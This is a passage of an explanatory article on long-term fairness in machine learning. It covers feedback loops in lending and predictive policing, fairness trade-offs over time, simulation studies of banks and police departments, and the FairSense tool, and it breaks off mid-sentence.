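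If the bank knows the consequences of loans this well, it doesn't need a parity rule. Liu and colleagues suggest that it could choose the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the invented example, this means lending to 40 percent of group b and giving up 5 units of profit per 100 members. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies a related idea to training, with an algorithm that searches for the most accurate model that satisfies stated limits on delayed impact. The algorithm uses a measure of how an earlier model's predictions affected each person in the data. A bank would first have to collect these measurements, which its ordinary repayment records may not contain.

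Other one-step models cover different consequences. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes one by Mouzannar and colleagues in which selection in one period changes how many members of a group are qualified in the next. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, a group's future size depends on how many of its current customers stay and how many new ones arrive. Fairness can therefore mean preserving a group's scores, its qualifications or its presence among the customers, and a rule that does well on one may do badly on another.

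### Patrols that produce their own evidence

The bank in the delayed-impact model knows every applicant's chance of repaying. A police force has to estimate crime rates from records, and its own patrols produce some of those records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled this with an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Their model has one officer and two areas, here called North and South. The urn contains balls of two colors, one for each area, which represent the crimes on record. Each day proceeds as follows:

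1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds one, the department adds a ball of that area's color.

The area without a patrol adds nothing to the records that day. In this model, patrols change only the records, not crime itself, whereas in the lending model the borrowers' own scores change.

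Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of patrols sent North then settles at a random value drawn from Beta(n_N, n_S), where n_N and n_S are the numbers of balls at the start. With one ball of each color, every split between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. With 60 balls for North and 40 for South, North's long-run share averages 60 percent, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The department never discovers that the crime rates are equal, and chance variation in its early records can permanently determine how it divides its patrols.

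If the crime rates differ, the probability that the next new ball belongs to South is

n_S λ_S / (n_N λ_N + n_S λ_S)

where λ_N and λ_S are the crime rates. Take rates of 10 percent in North and 11 percent in South. When each area has half the balls, the next new ball belongs to South with probability 52.4 percent. When South has 90 percent of the balls, the figure is 90.8 percent. South's share of the new balls is always a little larger than its share of the existing ones, so its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run all patrols go South, with probability one, although South has only 52.4 percent of the crime. Two assumptions carry the proof: the department allocates patrols in proportion to its records, and it learns about crime only from patrols.

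The proof describes a limit, which can take an extremely long time to approach. Without random variation, the formula implies that whenever North's recorded crimes grow by a factor of k, South's grow by k raised to the power λ_S/λ_N, which is 1.1 here. Starting from an even split, South would receive 90 percent of patrols only after North's recorded crimes had grown about 3.5-billion-fold. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, a ninefold increase would be enough. A department that discards old records will reach that split sooner, because recent patrols then determine most of its data. The theorem is therefore worrying mainly when crime rates differ substantially or the software discards old records. Small differences don't quickly concentrate patrols in one area, but they are still a problem because the department cannot correct a bad starting point.

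Crimes that residents report reduce the distortion because they enter the records no matter where the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, residents report crime at its true rate, and the crime rates are 10 and 20 percent, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends 73.2 percent of patrols South, compared with the 66.7 percent that would be proportional to crime. Under the same assumptions but with rates of 10 and 11 percent, it sends 53.6 percent instead of 52.4. Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasize that reported crimes cannot remove the feedback entirely, but the remaining error in these cases is modest.

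### Correcting for patrol frequency

Ensign and colleagues also prove that a simple change to the data corrects the urn model. After each discovery, the department draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball differs in color from the first. The department therefore discards a larger share of the discoveries from areas it patrols more often.

Suppose that both areas have a crime rate of 10 percent and that North receives 90 percent of patrols. In 1,000 days, the officer finds about 90 crimes in 900 visits to North and 10 crimes in 100 visits to South. The department keeps 10 percent of North's discoveries and 90 percent of South's, or 9 from each area, and the new records correctly show equal rates. In general, if x is North's share of the balls, the chances of adding a ball for each area on a given day are

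North: x λ_N (1 − x)

South: (1 − x) λ_S x

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, however patrols are currently allocated. The department could instead keep every discovery and give it a weight inversely proportional to how often police patrol the area. Survey statisticians do the same when they have sampled some groups more heavily than others. If the data also include reported crimes, the correction applies only to discoveries. Both methods work outside the prediction software, so a department could use them without being able to see how the software works. Simulations with crime records from Oakland, California, were consistent with both the runaway feedback and the correction.

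The correction assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate in each area. If officers stop and search people more aggressively in North, they will find more crimes per visit there, and the corrected records will show North as having more crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, and that their solution might not work when this assumption fails. They also aim for each area's share of the police to match its share of the crime. Residents might not consider that fair, particularly for offenses such as drug use, where a patrol may bring arrests that residents did not ask for.

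### Combining fair components

A numerical example illustrates the proof of Dwork and Ilvento's theorem on competing advertisers, which involves no feedback. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids with probability 0.8 to show each of them its advertisement. A seller of household goods bids for Ana with probability 0.5 and for Ben with probability 0.1, which is fair for its own purposes because Ana is more likely to buy. There is only one slot, and the seller wins it whenever both bid. Ana therefore sees the job advertisement with probability (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40, and Ben with probability (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72.

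The argument requires a single slot and two people who count as equal for one task but differ for the other, and neither condition seems unusual. Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose the advertiser before looking at the person. If the platform tosses a fair coin and lets only the chosen advertiser decide, Ana and Ben each see the job advertisement with probability 0.40. The platform need not modify either advertiser's classifier, but the slot is empty more often. For Ben, the chance that it shows anything falls from 82 percent to 45 percent.

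*From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2025) examines a different arrangement that is common on large platforms. One model retrieves a few hundred candidate items from millions. Several other models predict how the user will respond to each item, such as whether they will click on a job posting or apply for the job. The system adds up each item's predictions, using fixed weights, and shows the item with the highest total.

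Suppose that the system is choosing between two jobs, and that its predictions are equally accurate for everyone:

| | Chance of a click | Chance of an application | Value to group a | Value to group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

In this invented case, members of group a give clicks a weight of 0.8 and applications a weight of 0.2, and members of group b use the reverse weights. If the company tunes the system to suit group a, the larger group, everyone sees Job 1. Group a gets its best option, and group b gets 0.18 instead of 0.28. An audit of the click and application models would find nothing wrong with either.

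Hsu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting gap between two groups of otherwise similar users. Part of the limit depends on the models' errors, and the rest depends on how far the system's weights are from what each group wants. Better models reduce only the first part. The result assumes that everyone gets the same weights, which is common practice because setting weights by demographic group could itself count as discrimination. An upper limit does not prove that a gap exists, but the example shows how one can arise.

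They also state a minimum gap in benefit between groups that remains when retrieval works worse for some users, even if every later stage is perfect. Their proof is less convincing because it subtracts one group's maximum possible benefit from another's, which yields a minimum gap only if both groups reach their maximum. The idea is sound in the simplest case, where users value all responses equally, since no later stage can recommend a job that the first stage failed to retrieve. Their analysis covers a single interaction, which they call a major limitation because one bad experience can drive a user away.

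### Predictions that change what they predict

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues gave a general name, performative prediction, to situations in which a model's predictions change what it predicts. Gohar and colleagues describe it as a change in the data that results solely from deploying the model. The population D then depends on the model's settings θ, so the quantity to minimize is

average loss of θ on D(θ)

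A model that performs better on today's data can therefore perform worse on the data its use produces. It can also look more accurate than it is. If a police department sends every patrol to South, it will discover crime only there, and its software's predictions will appear correct.

This possibility can also work in favor of fairness. On fixed data, making a bank's policy fairer usually costs it some profit, but the bank will later face applicants whom its policy has changed. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, investigate when a fairer policy turns out better for the bank as well. In their model, the bank chooses a fairness weight w between 0 and 1 and sets its thresholds to minimize

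(1 − w) × bank's loss + w × unfairness

using existing data. Applicants then repay, default or receive a refusal, their scores change, and the bank applies the same thresholds to them again. A choice of w is dominated if another choice does at least as well on both the bank's loss and unfairness in this second round, and better on one of them.

The results depend on the definition of unfairness. The Rawlsian definition, named after the philosopher John Rawls, uses the burden on the worse-off group, such as its refusal rate, while the egalitarian definition uses the gap between the groups. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that under the Rawlsian definition, every choice of w, the weight on fairness, below some positive value is dominated, so ignoring fairness leaves both the bank and the worse-off group worse off than they could be. The theorem assumes that accepting a disadvantaged applicant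 at the bank's break-even point leaves that person, on average, in a condition that costs the bank less than the one a refusal would have left them in.

The earlier numbers show why this can happen. The bank expects to earn nothing on a loan to an applicant with p = 0.8, since 5 × 0.8 − 4 = 0. Suppose repaying that loan raises p to 0.88. The bank then expects to earn 5 × 0.88 − 4 = 0.4 on the next loan. If the applicant defaults instead, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The applicant has an 80 percent chance of repaying the first loan, so accepting them gives the bank an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in the second round. Refusing them leaves p at 0.8, and the expected gain in the second round is zero. For applicants slightly below 0.8, the bank expects to lose very little on the first loan, and the expected later gain is still close to 0.32.

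For a bank that counts only profits and losses on the loans it makes, the condition is that repaying one loan makes the borrower more likely to repay the next. This is the part of the theorem most open to challenge, because the model assumes that a given score always implies the same chance of repaying, however the person reached it. The points gained from a repayment therefore represent a real improvement. If a repayment raised the score but left the borrower as risky as before, the bank would not gain in this way. It might still benefit from learning who is reliable, but the model does not include that.

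### How much extra fairness pays for itself

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the theorem with 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from US credit-score data. They set a default to cost the bank 5 times what a repayment earned, removed 150 points for a default and 50 for a refusal, and varied the reward for repaying:

| Points added by a repayment | Fairness weights below this are dominated | Black applicants' threshold at that weight |
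|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

When the bank gave fairness no weight, its threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The more a repayment helps borrowers, the further the bank can lower the threshold before it has to give up later profit for fairness. White applicants' threshold stayed the same at these weights because, under the Rawlsian definition, the bank has no reason to refuse more of them.

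Under the egalitarian definition, the bank can also narrow the gap by refusing more people from the advantaged group, which loses it good customers. The theorem then requires two further conditions: the bank's gain on the disadvantaged group must exceed its loss on the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one. In a version of the test with a 75-point reward, the threshold for white applicants rose from around 600 to 700 as w approached 0.4. Since most applicants were white, the losses outweighed the gains, and the bank did best with no weight on fairness. The practical case for fairness is therefore much weaker when a rule closes the gap by serving the better-off group worse, apart from any moral objections to such a rule.

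These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that demographic parity can lower Black borrowers' scores. Full parity may push the bank past the point at which loans help borrowers, which a moderate weight on fairness can avoid. But the thresholds in the table do not show that the additional borrowers were better off, because the unfairness measure counts refusals. If the bank accepts someone with p = 0.5, its refusal rate improves, even though that person is as likely to lose 150 points by defaulting as to gain 75 by repaying. Valdrighi and colleagues use these point values to derive the same cut-off of 2/3 as in the earlier example. A bank whose break-even point is above 2/3 can help both itself and its borrowers, but not if it lowers the threshold too far.

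The comparison also leaves out the bank's first-round losses. These hardly matter near the break-even point, where the extra loans cost very little, but they could matter a lot at a threshold of 550.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn about measuring the bank's success by accuracy. Suppose the bank counts refusing an applicant who would have repaid as an error, just like lending to one who defaults. An applicant with p = 0.5 is the hardest to classify. If the bank lends to that person and they default, their score drops, and the bank can refuse them next time with more confidence. The bank's accuracy improves because its loan made the applicant a worse risk. In an extreme test in which scores could only fall, small fairness weights improved the bank's later accuracy while Black applicants became less likely to repay. When success was measured by profit, the bank gained nothing. A company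 that reports improvements in both fairness and accuracy after deployment should therefore also report what happened to its borrowers.

### Other results in favor of fairness constraints

Biased measurement strengthens the case for fairness rules. If a bank systematically underestimates one group's scores, it lends less to that group than is in its own interest. Liu and colleagues prove that the underestimate reduces lending to the group when the bank seeks profit or follows demographic parity, and also when it follows equal opportunity if the errors meet a further condition. Since the profit-seeking bank starts further below the lending rate that would be best for the group, a fairness rule can increase lending by more before it harms the group. The proof assumes that the errors all go in one direction, and the same conclusion does not follow from random errors that overrate some members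 and underrate others.

Liu and colleagues also describe a model by Hu and Chen (2018) of a labor market with temporary and permanent jobs. In this model, requiring demographic parity in temporary jobs provably leads to an equitable long-term balance in permanent ones. This resembles an old economic argument for affirmative action, that a temporary intervention can have lasting effects if it changes what workers and employers later do. The result was proved only for this model, and it would be unwise to apply it to lending, where defaulting on a first loan can leave the borrower worse off.

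*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) makes the broader claim that fairness optimized over time can improve a platform's overall performance. Enforcing fairness in every recommendation may reduce engagement, but a platform that keeps a balanced population of users and creators could do better in the long run. The mechanism is plausible, given how one group of users dwindled in Pagan and colleagues' simulated recommender. However, one of De Pasquale and colleagues' illustrations shows a trade-off. In simulations of 100 users, showing people a wider range of opinions reduced both polarization and engagement. They attribute the trade-off partly to choosing the additional content at random, and expect better results from a method that looks for different viewpoints a user will still find relevant.

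### Conflicts that depend on fixed populations

Some fairness criteria conflict on any fixed dataset. For one group, let r be the share of applicants who would repay, t the share of good applicants the bank approves, and v the share of approved applicants who repay. The share of bad applicants the bank approves is then

f = t × r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v

Suppose a bank approves 75 percent of the applicants who would repay, and 90 percent of those it approves do repay. These figures are the same in groups a and b, but 60 percent of all applicants in group a would repay, compared with 40 percent in group b. The bank then approves 12.5 percent of the applicants who would not repay in group a and 5.6 percent in group b. When the share of applicants who would repay differs between groups, no adjustment can equalize all three measures, except in special cases such as a perfect predictor. Chouldechova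 and, independently, Kleinberg and colleagues proved well-known versions of this conflict.

Those proofs take r as given. If the bank's decisions gradually bring the two groups' repayment rates together, the same t and v produce the same f in both groups, and the conflict disappears. Valdrighi and colleagues cite work by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) showing that the effects of decisions can remove the incompatibility between common fairness measures. This requires decisions that bring the groups closer together, which a parity rule does not guarantee. In the invented lending example with a small group b, demographic parity raises group a's average score by 42 points and lowers group b's by 0.75, so it would probably make the conflict worse.

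## What simulations of lending and policing show

The proofs about lending cover one or two rounds, and the proof about patrols describes a limit that a police department may never approach. Real systems fall between these two cases. A bank might retrain its model every few months on borrowers whose scores its earlier loans have changed, while some of the people it refused stop applying. Each process is easy to describe, but together they soon produce equations too hard to solve. Researchers therefore write a program with a rule for each step, run it for hundreds or thousands of rounds, and repeat the run with different random numbers to see how much the results vary.

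In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) point out that credit datasets are snapshots collected under a single approval rule, so they don't show how applicants would have responded to a different one. A bank could find out by trying several rules on real borrowers, including some it expected to fail, but Palit and colleagues consider that unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations.

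### Lending over many rounds

In 2020, Google released ML-fairness-gym, a set of components for building such simulations. The lending version extends Liu and colleagues' model from one round of lending to many. In each round, it randomly draws whether the borrower repays and updates the borrower's score before the next decision. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists three other settings: using limited staff to monitor sites for incidents, admitting students when applicants can pay for preparation courses, and distributing a vaccine.

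*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour et al., 2020) introduced the software and covers lending, admissions and monitoring. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the lending results. One simulated bank maximized profit, and another maximized profit while keeping equal opportunity at every step.

Part of Liu and colleagues' one-round result held up. The equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group and lent it too much. The group's credit scores fell, and the gap between the groups ended wider than under the profit-seeking bank. But the group received many more loans over the whole simulation. Srinivasan concludes that either bank could be called better for the group, depending on whether credit scores or access to loans matter more. The simulation doesn't track what borrowers did with the money, so it can't settle that question.

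The other finding could not have come from a one-round analysis. The bank approved good applicants from both groups at equal rates at every step, but the rates were unequal over the simulation as a whole. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Good applicants in group a | Approved | Good applicants in group b | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 18 (90%) |
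| Year 2 | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Both years | 100 | 82 (82%) | 100 | 58 (58%) |

An auditor who tests the bank every year finds no gap, but one who pools two years finds a gap of 24 points, because most of group b's good applicants came in the year when the bank was strict. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. The yearly figures seem the better test of whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, while the pooled figures are more relevant to which group got the credit.

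### Applicants who stop applying

Dankloff writes in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* that research on long-term fairness has mainly modeled how decisions change applicants' qualifications, such as their credit scores. In Eutopia, a simulator by Palit and colleagues, decisions also change who applies.

The simulator contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US census data in which men are better off. A borrower who repays becomes wealthier. People apply more often if their group is relatively wealthy or has recently had many applications approved. The effect of approvals is equally strong in both groups, so the groups initially differ only in their members' circumstances.

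The bank uses a learning algorithm that takes into account how applicants will respond to its policy. Palit and colleagues gave it various objectives and averaged the results over ten runs:

| Bank's objective | Profit (millions) | Final gap in average wealth | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal opportunity | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
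| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |

The penalty for unequal opportunity made little difference because the bank met that condition early. The software raises a penalty's weight while the bank violates the condition and lowers it afterwards, so the bank was soon maximizing almost nothing but profit. By then, approval rates for men and women differed by only about one percentage point. But men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at roughly 5 to 7 percent and then fell to 1.8 percent. A test of equal opportunity on the bank's current applicants would not reveal this, because women who have stopped applying are not in the data.

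Palit and colleagues also tried a standard learning algorithm that ignored how applicants respond. Under most objectives, it ended up approving almost everybody. Approving everybody satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity, but the wealth gap grew to more than 3,100, the widest in the experiment. Men applied more often, so they received more of the loans.

The paper concludes that a bank should aim for equal outcomes instead of equal decisions, but its results support a narrower conclusion, because only the direct penalty on the gap worked well. A bank that tried to maximize the wealth of the poorer group was also aiming at outcomes, yet it finished with a gap of 3,082 after women had gained about ten times as much as men.

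Some of the averages also need careful interpretation. For one version of equal opportunity, Palit and colleagues report an average gap of 208 with a standard deviation of 1,329. If all ten gaps were positive, they could not vary that much around 208, so large gaps in opposite directions must have partly canceled out. The best result is more reliable because its standard deviation is only 82.

### Training on a model's own decisions

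Retraining adds another problem because the new model learns from records that the old one helped to produce. Suppose a bank marks every refused applicant as a bad risk in its records, then trains its next model on those records. In the lending example with a single threshold, the model approves 75 percent of the good applicants in each group. The records therefore list only 45 of the 60 good applicants in group a as good, and only 30 of the 40 in group b.

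If the next model approves 75 percent of applicants like those the records label good, it approves only 56 percent of applicants who really are good. A third model, trained the same way, approves 42 percent of them. The bank would not notice, because each model scores 75 percent in both groups when tested against the bank's own records.

Small differences between groups can also grow. If each model finds 75 percent of the recorded good applicants in group a but 65 percent in group b, the true gap widens from 10 points to almost 15 by the third model. Good applicants from group b are then about two thirds as likely to get a loan as those from group a, down from 87 percent at the start. This arithmetic assumes that every model makes the same proportion of errors and that the bank never lends as an experiment. A few loans to people below the threshold would give the bank some correct labels.

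A bank that trains only on approved loans avoids these false labels but still has the problem of selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) tests a method for this situation on simulated applicants with credit scores from 1 to 10, over 10,000 rounds. The simulation specifies whether each applicant would have repaid, so the researchers can compute the true disparity. With a suitably tuned setting, the method improved long-term fairness. Tuning would presumably be harder for a real bank, which can't measure the true disparity.

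### Three cities, three kinds of crime data

Police software has a similar problem, and the results of simulating it depend heavily on where the crime records come from. Lum and Isaac used police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California (*To predict and serve?*, 2016). Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova simulated victims' reports in Bogotá, Colombia (*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, 2021). Semsar, Waters and colleagues used crimes found by patrols in Baltimore, with and without reports from residents (*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, 2026).

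| | Oakland | Bogotá | Baltimore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the software uses | Drug crimes known to police | Victims' reports | Crimes that patrols find, sometimes also reports |
| Do patrols add records? | Only in an additional experiment | No | Yes |
| Do patrols reduce crime? | No | No | No |
| Standard for comparison | Drug use estimated from a health survey | Simulated crime, including unreported crime | Recorded crime, treated as complete |

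All three studies used either a published method from PredPol, a large US vendor of predictive policing software, or a similar one. The method comes from earthquake research. Each crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby, as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks, and the software flags the places with the highest predicted risk.

Lum and Isaac first compared police records with estimated drug use. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although the estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly. They then ran PredPol's algorithm for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. This disparity didn't require feedback, since the algorithm was reproducing the pattern in the records. In Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase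 human bias*, Lum said there was nothing wrong with the algorithm itself.

To test for feedback, the simulation added 20 percent to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent officers, and fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm. The algorithm increasingly predicted that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) points out that this result does not depend on the estimates of drug use, because even representative data would become unrepresentative if patrols added crimes to the data in this way. But the 20 percent is an assumption, and the simulation provides no evidence that real patrols have such an effect.

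The Oakland study is better evidence about what happens when a department feeds drug records into software like PredPol's than about how PredPol's customers use it. The news organization The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve actual predictions made for a police department. According to Akpinar and colleagues, PredPol says that it uses neither drug offenses nor arrests.

Akpinar and colleagues studied predictions based on crimes reported by victims, the data that vendors say they prefer. A survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá asked whether they had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014 and whether they had reported it. The share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13 to 33 percent across the city's 19 urban districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, removed the unreported crimes, and used the rest to choose 50 hot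 spots a day, each covering one square kilometer.

The district of Usaquén, for example, had more crime per resident than the district of Kennedy but fewer reports. In Usaquén, 18 percent of residents had been victims of crime and 13 percent of those victims reported it, which gives 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13 percent had been victims and 28 percent of them reported it, which gives 3.6. The software predicted 20 percent of the correct number of hot spots in Usaquén and 126 percent in Kennedy. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, one area needed 2.7 times as much crime as an area in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

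The simulation has no feedback loop, because patrols do not affect the simulated reports. A much simpler method, a moving average of past crimes in each area, produced similar disparities, so the problem comes mainly from the data. This problem also matters for the urn model, because Ensign and colleagues assumed that reports reflect true crime rates.

Akpinar and colleagues tried an obvious repair, dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This made the number of hot spots in each district more accurate, but their locations were often still wrong. Dividing by the rate raises all of a district's predictions by the same proportion, so it can't reveal which neighborhoods' crimes are missing from the records. In the district of Engativá, the repair moved the amount of crime needed for a hot spot further from its correct value. A department that checked only the number of hot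 spots per district would think the repair had worked.

These conditions favored the software, because the researchers generated the crimes with the same type of model they used for prediction. But the results don't show which communities would lose out elsewhere. US research that Akpinar and colleagues review finds no consistent link between a neighborhood's poverty and its crime-reporting rate, and one study found the highest reporting rate for assaults in which both offender and victim were Black.

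### Comparing software with the practice it replaces

If Baltimore's police stopped using predictive software, they would still have to decide where to send officers. Lum and Isaac acknowledge that human analysts have often relied on the same data, with unequal results. Their simulation shows a twofold disparity under the algorithm, but it can't show whether the software would have made things better or worse, because it doesn't include what the analysts would have chosen. The Markup reports that PredPol's founders later compared the software with human analysts in Los Angeles and found similar overall arrest rates for people of color under both.

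Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's method with hot-spot policing, the conventional practice of mapping past crimes and sending officers where they cluster. One of their maps used the previous month's crimes, which is closer to normal practice. Another used about a year of crimes, to match the information PredPol had. Without the second map, PredPol might have done better simply because it had more data.

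The simulation covered 300 days from January 1, 2019, and each day went as follows:

1. The software assigned officers to neighborhoods on the basis of known crimes.
2. The program took the crimes that Baltimore had actually recorded for that day and decided at random which ones the officers detected. One officer in a neighborhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a crime there, two had 75 percent, and three had 87.5 percent.
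3. The program added the detected crimes to the software's data. In half of the settings, it also added crimes that residents reported, with a probability of 40 percent for each crime.

Semsar and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times in each of eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, reports or no reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They measured accuracy as the share of crimes detected. They measured fairness between Black and White neighborhoods and among all neighborhoods, using the share of police each received and how that compared with its share of crime.

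Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's method was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest racial gap in police shares in five and the smallest racial gap relative to crime in six. It was also the fairest among individual neighborhoods in six. But its results got worse over time in more settings than those of the maps:

| Settings in which fairness declined, out of eight | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
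|---|---|---|---|
| Among all neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between races, relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between races, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

PredPol's method also amplified bias faster than the maps on most measures. On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six settings. A single day is a noisy measure, but the result is consistent with PredPol losing its lead in a longer simulation. Semsar and colleagues did not run the simulation longer because changes in the city's crime would have made it hard to tell what was causing the trend.

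Even an improving trend can be misleading. If one group of neighborhoods starts with more police and the software gradually shifts officers to the other, the gap shrinks to zero and then reopens in the opposite direction. In every setting where racial fairness seemed to improve, the trend was toward sending officers to the group that started with fewer.

The direction of the bias depended on the type of crime. A neighborhood was over-policed if it received a larger share of police than its share of recorded crime. When the software used only aggravated assaults, nearly all of the neighborhoods it most often over-policed were Black. When PredPol's method used all crimes, eight of the ten neighborhoods it most often over-policed were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighborhoods still had more police on average in most simulations, so this result does not mean that White residents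 generally faced more policing. But a city can't assume that the Oakland pattern applies to its own data.

Semsar and colleagues rightly call the overall picture mixed. The eight settings share the same city and crime records, so success in seven of them is weaker evidence than success in seven of eight cities would be. The simulations also use the same reporting rate for every neighborhood, which removes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. The comparison with hot-spot maps can help a city choose between the two methods, but it does not show that either is acceptable, since both concentrated officers through feedback.

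### How much depends on the assumptions

Lending simulations differ on something as basic as what a default does to the borrower:

| Study | Repayment | Default | Borrower gains on average if the chance of repaying is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | +75 points | −150 points | 2/3 |
| *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* | +1 point | −1 point | 1/2 |
| Palit and colleagues | Wealth rises | No change | 0 |

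Under Liu and colleagues' numbers, a borrower with even odds of repaying a loan loses 37.5 points on average by taking it. Under the rule in the second row, the same loan has no average effect, and in Eutopia it benefits the borrower. Over-lending, which caused the harm in the first two lending studies, therefore can't hurt borrowers in Eutopia. The bank that equalized men's and women's wealth might look considerably worse if defaults made people poorer.

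Real data can replace some of these assumptions. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) uses D'Amour and colleagues' lending environment with repayment probabilities taken from two datasets of actual loans. But loan records can't show how the borrowers would have fared if they had been refused.

In the policing simulations, the most questionable assumption is that patrols have no effect on crime. If officers deter crime, fewer crimes occur where the software sends them, which could produce a balancing loop. Field experiments have had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues cite one in Pittsburgh in which serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols there, so such patrols would add very little to arrest data. An experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime.

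Researchers also choose their simulations for a purpose. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses its simple lending environment partly because fairness rules designed for fixed data are known to fail there. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but the share of published simulations with bad outcomes therefore cannot be used to estimate how common those outcomes are in real systems. A simulation can show that certain assumptions are enough to cause harm. Estimating how often the harm occurs would require measurements from many real banks and police departments, such as how far a default lowers a borrower's score, how many refused applicants never return, and what share of crimes residents report in each neighborhood.

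## FairSense: simulating a design before it is built

A team designing a lending system has to choose a policy before anyone knows how much a default will lower a borrower's credit score. If the team runs only one simulation, the result depends on its guess. FairSense, a tool that She and colleagues developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, runs the simulation with many different values. It then ranks design choices and assumptions by how much they affect fairness over time, so the team can concentrate on the few that matter while the design is still easy to change.

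Biswas, She and Kang (2023) argued in *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* that software engineers' existing techniques are poor at detecting feedback loops because the effects build up gradually. According to the program of the software engineering conference ICSE (2025), FairSense targets systems whose model learns from tables of past cases with known outcomes. This includes credit scoring but excludes most software that writes text or recognizes faces.

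### The parts of a simulation

The developer describes the system and its environment in five parts:

| Part | What it does | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns a person's data into a prediction | Estimates the chance of repaying |
| Decision maker | Turns the prediction into a decision | Approves applicants above a threshold |
| Environment state | Holds the population's current characteristics | Everyone's group and credit score |
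| Shift function | Changes the state after each decision, partly at random | Moves scores after a loan or a refusal |
| Sampling function | Selects the part of the state that the system observes | Draws this round's applicants |

If the environment is in state q and the system makes decision d, the shift function S gives a probability for each possible next state, and the program draws one of them:

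q′ ~ S(q, d)

In the lending case, She and colleagues draw changes in score from normal distributions, one for approved applicants and another for refused ones. The model can stay the same throughout, or the program can retrain it on the sampling function's output.

Each part has parameters. The developer can choose the system parameters, such as the lending policy, but can't control the environmental parameters, such as the points a borrower loses by defaulting. A configuration assigns a value to every parameter.

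### One configuration over two rounds

In an invented example, a profit-maximizing bank lends to anyone with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying, the break-even point from the earlier lending example. That chance corresponds to a score of 620. A repayment adds 16 points to a score, a default removes 40 and a refusal removes 4. There are two groups of 100 people. In group a, 60 people have a score of 650 and a 90 percent chance of repaying. In group b, 40 people have a score of 620 and an 80 percent chance of repaying. Everyone else in both groups has a score of 580.

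1. The sampling function selects applicants. Here, everyone applies.
2. The model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank approves 60 people from group a and 40 from group b. The gap in approval rates is 20 points.
3. The shift function draws the results. In this run, 54 borrowers from group a repay and 6 default, while 32 from group b repay and 8 default.
4. The shift function updates the scores. Group a's defaulters fall to 610 and group b's to 580, so all of them are now below the threshold. Refused applicants fall to 576.
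5. In the second round, the bank approves 54 people from group a and 32 from group b. The gap is now 22 points.

The record of every round is called a trace. Another run of the same configuration would produce a different trace. For example, if 36 borrowers from group b happened to repay instead of 32, the gap would shrink to 18 points.

### Scoring the traces

She and colleagues propose two measures of long-term unfairness. If Fₜ is the gap in round t and the run has k rounds, they are

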